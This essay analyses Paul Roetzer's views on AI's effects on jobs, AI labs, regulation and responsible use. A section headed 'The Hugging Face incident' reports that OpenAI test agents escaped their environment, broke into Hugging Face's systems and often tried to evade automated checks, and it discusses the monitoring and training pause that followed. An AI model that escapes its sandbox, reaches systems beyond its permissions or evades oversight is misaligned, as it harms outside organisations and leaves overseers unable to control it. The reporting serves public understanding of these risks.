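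A study by Ramp, which provides corporate cards, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, gives his opponents some support. The researchers used card and bill payments to see which of more than 21,000 American firms were paying for AI, then compared changes in their headcount. In the two years after adoption, the heaviest spenders grew total headcount by about 10% and entry-level headcount by 12%. Lighter adopters showed no statistically significant change.

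On SmarterX's show in July, Roetzer objected that fast-growing firms have always hired, and that a firm adding 30 people might have added 300 without AI. Ramp's researchers acknowledged part of this problem, noting that the heavy adopters were already larger, more technical and faster growing. Roetzer went too far in calling the study "basically meaningless" without that comparison, since it shows that heavy AI use and more entry-level hiring can go together. He made a better point about scale, which is that if a company with 50,000 employees cuts 20% of them, it would take 125 startups, each growing from 20 to 100 employees, to replace the 10,000 lost jobs.

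Roetzer also infers the labs' intentions from their sales pitches. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that the AI industry could earn more than $30 trillion a year. He compared that with total American wages of $13.4 trillion and software sales of at most $500 billion, and concluded that the labs aim to replace human labor. Ng thinks labs talk about replacing workers so that they can price their products relative to salaries. Both could be right about the motive, but the motive isn't evidence of whether the labs will succeed.

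### Gates's change of mind, taxes and retraining

Bill Gates joined Roetzer's side of the argument on August 26, 2026. Three years earlier, the Microsoft co-founder had called AI's effects manageable. He now expected "far fewer" jobs, according to Mediaite's *Bill Gates Shouts a Five-Alarm Warning About the Dangers of AI*. AI's progress in coding had helped change his mind. Gates thinks the comparison with farming fails because AI will spread across the whole economy at once, leaving little room for one industry to take in workers who lose jobs in another, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He expects much of the change within about a decade, while the shift away from farming took generations. This answers George better than Roetzer does because it explains why new work might not arrive in time.

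Roetzer welcomed the essay and said his podcast had been making the same argument for three years. He fully agreed with Gates that nobody had a plan, but argued that because companies move slowly, there was still time to make one. He also said he would now support slowing AI development so that society could absorb what already exists, though he didn't expect it to happen.

Gates proposed reserving some jobs for people and phasing AI into others over years or decades. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) asked who would decide which jobs qualify. Gates also proposed taxing robots and AI tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage. Employers now pay payroll tax on wages but can often write off a robot immediately, so the tax system favors robots over workers. A tax would slow replacement a little and help pay for retraining and a safety net. Fortune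 (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposes the tax.

Roetzer recalled making a similar suggestion the year before, that companies that replace people with AI should pay tax on the AI they use to do it. A tax on all tokens also falls on companies that give their existing staff better tools. A tax only on replacement avoids this, but the government would have to establish why each job disappeared, and Roetzer believes that companies hide the reason.

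Roetzer also wants employers to assess each role's exposure to AI, retrain people and redesign their jobs before considering layoffs. At SmarterX, he has added managing AI agents to every job description. He hopes AI will make it possible to start millions of small businesses with few employees, which could offset job losses elsewhere.

Retraining is more certain to help the individual worker than the workforce as a whole. Roetzer says that companies should hire only people who are good with AI, and that those who refuse to learn will have no job in three years. He also says that employees who are good with AI reduce the number of people a company needs. So in a business that isn't growing, a successful training program could speed up the job losses it is meant to prevent. Avoiding a net loss would require someone to create more jobs.

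### What the employment data show

Young workers have seen the clearest change. The July episode covered an earlier Stanford study of records from the payroll company ADP, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen about 16% since ChatGPT's release. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) updated that work and found employment in this group 19% below that of its peers. The 19% is a gap between groups, not the share of jobs AI has destroyed. It could also widen because young people are finding work in less exposed occupations.

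France shows a similar pattern. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, however, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young people were also getting hired less in jobs with little exposure, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Something other than AI must therefore explain part of the decline there.

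Managers have expected more job cuts than they made. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, which Kaput summarized in the August episode, only 14% of respondents at organizations using AI said it had contributed to a decline in their workforce. The year before, 32% of respondents had expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce over the next year. The groups aren't identical, so the comparison is rough. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected a reduction over the next year. About 80% said individuals had become more productive, but only 30% reported any effect on operating profit. This fits Roetzer's account of slow organizations, since people are saving time but most companies haven't turned that into cost savings.

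So far, the evidence for a slowdown in hiring young people is much stronger than the evidence for the loss of millions of jobs. A New York Times analysis that Kaput cited in July estimated that AI may already have destroyed tens of thousands of jobs. Roetzer's slope is consistent with this evidence, but he hasn't said how steep it is, so almost any gradual change would fit.

### Whether delay prevents job losses

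Roetzer and his opponents can agree that companies are slow to adopt AI but disagree about how this affects jobs. He thinks the delay mostly postpones job losses. But a long enough delay can prevent some of them, because demand has time to grow.

The marketing team needed 54% more work to keep all ten people. If the time savings arrive over three years, demand for its work must grow about 15% a year, which few established companies manage. Over ten years, 4.4% a year is enough. But AI will keep improving during that time. If the eventual saving is 60% instead of 35%, demand must grow almost 10% a year even over ten years.

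Layoff figures could leave out much of the change. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that about 2% of its staff leave each month and that he replaces them with people skilled in AI. A company with the same turnover that hired no replacements would shrink by more than a fifth in a year without layoffs. In an informal poll of Roetzer's listeners in May, about 15% said their organization was replacing roles through attrition or hiring freezes, roughly twice the share that reported cutting staff because of AI.

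Better evidence would come from linking payroll records to sales and AI spending, then comparing firms that were growing at the same rate before they adopted AI. If delay only postpones job losses, heavy adopters should end up with fewer employees than similar firms, and the same should later happen to firms that adopt AI later. If companies reassign people and find new demand, their headcount should not fall as sales grow. Researchers would also need to follow today's 22- to 25-year-olds into their thirties to see whether those who didn't get an office job eventually get one at similar pay or remain in the kind of work Roetzer fears for them.

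## What Roetzer says about AI companies, regulation and responsible use

Roetzer mainly criticizes the frontier labs for building general intelligence and leaving everyone else to deal with the consequences. In The Artificial Intelligence Show's *OpenAI Pauses Some AI Training, Anthropic Controversy*, recorded on August 24, 2026, he said their leaders had talked for years about AI upending work and perhaps wiping out humanity, but "never had a plan for what that meant." He thought their recent, more hopeful tone had come too late to win the public back.

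Roetzer gives AI labs credit when they study the consequences of AI. In April, OpenAI published an analysis of about 900 occupations, based on whether AI could do the work, whether lower prices would raise demand enough to keep people employed, and whether the work would still need a person. OpenAI put 18% of American jobs at higher risk of automation. On The Artificial Intelligence Show, Roetzer said he would love to see every lab do this and that Anthropic had been leading the way. He also thought the analysis essentially concluded that "we really just don't know."

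### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Roetzer has argued since 2025 that the labs' models overtake one another within months, so data, products and access to customers will decide who wins. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which he and Kaput discussed in April, supports the first claim. The four best models were within 25 Elo points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. At that gap, the top model would win only about 54% of votes against the fourth. Roetzer advises companies to test each new model on their own routine tasks instead of relying on published benchmarks.

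By August he expected the labs to keep their most powerful models for themselves, chosen partners and the government, at least for a time. He thought the models on sale would still be good enough for most businesses. But access might matter more than he suggested in 2025 to a company whose competitor is one of those partners.

On April 20, Roetzer said he had no inside information but, if he had to put odds on it, he didn't think Altman would still be OpenAI's chief executive 12 months later. He thought the most logical outcome was for Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, to take over before the end of 2026. He said Altman seemed unenthusiastic about running a publicly traded company, had faced attacks on his home and no longer sounded as if he was having fun. Taylor had been co-chief executive of Salesforce and had founded a company that builds AI agents.

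Altman was still in charge in late August. By December 1, The Artificial Intelligence Show had run headlines about Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia and his return, but none about a change at the top of OpenAI. The Taylor forecast has less than four weeks left and will probably fail, while the 12-month forecast runs until April 2027. Both rest largely on weak evidence, namely how Altman comes across in interviews.

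Roetzer is more sympathetic to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In August, the investor Gavin Baker repeated a rumor that Amodei expected Anthropic to end up as the only private company in the world. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas called this completely false, and Roetzer called it absurd. Baker also argued that Amodei's warnings had helped the campaigns against data centers. Amodei replied that people had distrusted companies and governments for decades. Roetzer said he wasn't trying to stick up for Amodei but thought Amodei was honest about his beliefs, and added that Altman had warned about jobs as much as anybody. That answers the charge of bad faith but not Baker's point about data centers, because an honest warning can still turn people against them.

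He has said less about Google, whose cloud division sponsors some of his work. On August 31, he said Google was "radio silent" about agents escaping control, though he assumed it was building the same kind of system.

### The Hugging Face incident

The February 2026 notes to The Artificial Intelligence Show's *Something Big Is Happening, Claude Safety Risks, AI for Customer Success* already described labs racing to ship products while safety questions grew. Roetzer's view hardened that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took days to notice.

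By August 3, Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached real organizations. Roetzer told SmarterX's listeners that day that this seemed "very much like the beginning." He took some comfort from Anthropic's conclusion that no model had pursued a goal of its own. He was more worried about ordinary companies giving agents access to their documents, because agents are built to pursue goals and he wasn't sure they would respect the permissions people set.

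Four weeks later he was more alarmed. METR and Redwood Research had sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days, and Roetzer stressed that OpenAI had let them study only about a week of the agents' activity. One of the researchers, Redwood's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, concluded that agents' ability to pursue large, harmful goals was growing faster than people's ability to understand what the agents were doing. Roetzer read this conclusion aloud on SmarterX's show and asked how anyone was supposed to control such systems.

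He then said the agents had shown a desire to deceive, which went further than the evidence. Kaput had just reported METR's finding that the agents often tried to evade automated checks but only rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Roetzer also said that future models would read about the incident, perhaps in his own transcripts, and try not to get caught, which is plausible but still a guess.

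Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, blames OpenAI. She told Amanpour and Company that OpenAI had given agents hacking tools and an impossible task, then run them in an insecure environment with no monitoring. Roetzer also criticized OpenAI for not noticing the trouble, which he said began around May 7 and was discovered on July 19. He was recalling the dates from memory and called the gap about six weeks, but those dates are more than ten weeks apart. If Khlaaf is right, competent engineering would prevent much of the danger. The case for a pause is stronger if Greenblatt is right that oversight is falling behind even when people try.

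### A pause he doesn't expect

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It set a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and estimated that the monitoring would take about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In March 2025, Roetzer had said that one of the likelier obstacles to AGI was a lab halting work on a model it couldn't control. OpenAI's pause came close to that, although the company soon resumed most of the work.

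On August 24, Roetzer said the pause could be a big deal if other labs followed, but would hardly affect business users. He also expected that freely available models would match the paused ones within six to 12 months and that nobody would hold those back. A week later, he said governments and labs should ideally pause training runs, but "this is not gonna happen."

Roetzer thought the labs would have to organize any slowdown themselves, because the government couldn't handle the complexity. But they may not be able to do it without the government. On September 12, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow the growth of frontier capabilities. Parekh (2026) explained in *AI* that Amodei also asked for protection from antitrust law, which punishes competitors for coordinating. Amodei's rivals agreed with him, and Trump called the danger a hoax. Roetzer's pessimism has held up so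 far, because the labs kept releasing stronger models through the autumn.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, then warned publicly that AI was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. PBS News interviewed him for *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) on the day OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behavior by its models. David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, criticized the company's culture in an essay calling for safety standards like those of the nuclear industry, according to PowerTalk 96.7's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

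Roetzer and Kaput made OpenAI's "mounting safety concerns," including Robinson's warning, the lead topic of episode 247 on October 20. The next week's episode covered gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and Amodei's defense of Anthropic's safety record. In August, Roetzer had read out comments from lab staff who signed a statement on pacing AI, and explained that he pays attention to insiders because they see models that the public hasn't seen. People who resign also have less to gain from hype than an executive raising money. But the unhappiest employees are the most likely to leave, so it is hard to tell from their accounts how many colleagues agree.

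### Government and public opinion

In March 2025, Roetzer expected the US government to keep regulation and copyright suits from slowing AI, and to take partial control of the technology. He also expected public backlash to grow.

He was only partly right about regulation. Trump signed an executive order on AI regulation in December 2025. An earlier draft, discussed in CSIS's *Trump’s Draft AI Preemption Order, EU AI Act Delays*, had proposed overriding state AI laws. But SmarterX reported that the White House proposed vetting models in May 2026, then backed off. The federal government also briefly restricted leading models. In June it made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, lifting the ban by early July, and it controlled access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 when that model came out. States kept acting too. New York's AI safety law took effect in November, according to Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The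 Chips Are Down*.

His copyright forecast was more accurate. The music generator Suno lost a case in Germany that summer, and the show described another ruling in September as reshaping AI training. The labs still released stronger models despite both rulings.

The bans and staggered releases fit his second expectation, partial government control, as does the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to SmarterX, the Trump administration told the company in February 2026 to remove its limits on military use of Claude or face blacklisting. Anthropic refused because it opposed the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI took the contract within hours. Platformer argued that if Anthropic gave in, nothing would stop the Pentagon from building such systems, because the law hardly restricts them.

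The dispute was a headline topic in three consecutive weekly editions of Roetzer's show, and 62% of respondents to the show's informal poll sided with Anthropic.

In April, Roetzer said AI had become too important for the government to leave to three to five private companies. He could see the government spending well over $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and training within one to two years, unless it took over a lab, which he didn't favor. By comparison, companies worldwide invested about $582 billion in AI in 2025.

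He doesn't trust Washington to use such power well. Four months after Trump's December order, he said the government was not on a path to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% of Americans trusted it to do so, the lowest share in any country in the Stanford report, and he thought the low trust was justified. Yet he is open to strong rules. When Douglas suggested barring profitable companies from laying off more than 5% of their staff a year, Roetzer called it "a really smart thing," though a government he considers incapable would have to enforce it.

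His forecast of a backlash was the most accurate of the three. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area. Pennsylvania now requires developers to pay the full electricity costs of their sites and win local approval first, and New York paused permits for large new centers for up to a year. By November, the show was reporting that midterm voters had rejected data centers.

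Roetzer says he isn't dismissing environmental concerns, but he believes the economy would stall or crash without the spending on data centers. He had expected about 90% of his listeners to oppose a data center in their community. In a small poll, 36% opposed one, 24% would accept one outright, and 29% would accept one with strict conditions.

### The Responsible AI Manifesto

Roetzer published his Responsible AI Manifesto for Marketing and Business in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. In it, he argues that AI should assist people instead of acting autonomously, and that people remain accountable for every decision, even when AI helped to make it. He says companies should be open about how they collect data and use AI, never knowingly use AI to deceive, and retrain their staff. They should also personalize marketing without invading privacy, even where the law doesn't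 yet require this.

Suppose a furniture store wants AI to write 20,000 personalized emails to customers who haven't bought anything for a year. The manifesto would affect the campaign like this:

| Principle | What the store does |
|---|---|
| People stay accountable | A named manager approves the campaign before anything goes out |
| No deception | The manager removes an invented customer review and a false "only two left" |
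| Privacy | The AI uses past purchases, but doesn't guess who is pregnant or divorcing |
| Openness | The store tells customers that it uses AI to tailor its emails |
| Retraining | The copywriter learns to test and improve the campaigns |

The first row is the hard part. Spending one minute on each email would take 333 hours, more than eight working weeks, so the manager reads a random sample of 200. If 1% of the emails contain a false claim, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 18%, and about 20 customers will probably get a false email. The manager is accountable in both cases, but the manifesto doesn't say how much checking is enough.

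It also predates the agents Roetzer now recommends. A model that plans a campaign and builds other agents to run it is hard to describe as merely assistive, even if a person approves the emails. A written principle doesn't restrain software, so if the store is worried that an agent will ignore its instructions, it should give the agent an account that can write drafts but can't send them.

Even with that precaution, the manifesto doesn't address most of the dangers Roetzer described in August, which arise inside the labs before marketers get the model. Its principles are useful against fake reviews and intrusive targeting. To address the risks from frontier models, someone would have to inspect the labs and have the power to stop them.

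### Whom the warnings serve

Some investors see warnings about AI safety as a disguised attempt at regulatory capture, in which large companies win rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If a safety license cost $20 million a year, it would take all the revenue of a startup with $20 million in sales, but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's, which was running at $65 billion a year by the end of July. OpenAI's revenue chief made a related accusation in a leaked memo, that Anthropic was built on fear, restriction and the idea that a small elite should control AI.

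Critics of the industry reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In Tech Won't Save Us' *Don’t Fear the “Rogue” AI* (2026), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio argues that stories about all-powerful AI, and the rules tech companies propose in response, make it harder to push for real solutions to the harm generative AI already causes.

Roetzer says he doesn't understand why the investors dismiss every warning this way. He thinks people who believe the technology is dangerous should say so. That defends their sincerity, but a sincere warning can still lead to a rule that protects big companies. The better reply is that the pause he wants would slow the largest labs most, because they do the most advanced training, and would give smaller rivals time to catch up. The objection is stronger against permanent licensing or limits on free models.

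He also faces a charge of inconsistency because he urges companies to adopt AI quickly but wishes the labs would slow down. In arguing for a pause, he says companies could spend the time learning to use the models they already have. The two positions can fit together, since a business can train its staff on today's tools without wanting a more powerful model next month.

But the money those businesses pay helps fund the next model. Roetzer expects demand for models and computing power to "skyrocket" as companies adopt AI. One marketing department makes no difference to a lab's budget, but his company teaches tens of thousands of people. Buyers could reduce the conflict by favoring labs that let outside evaluators in and let them publish their findings. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to doing both.
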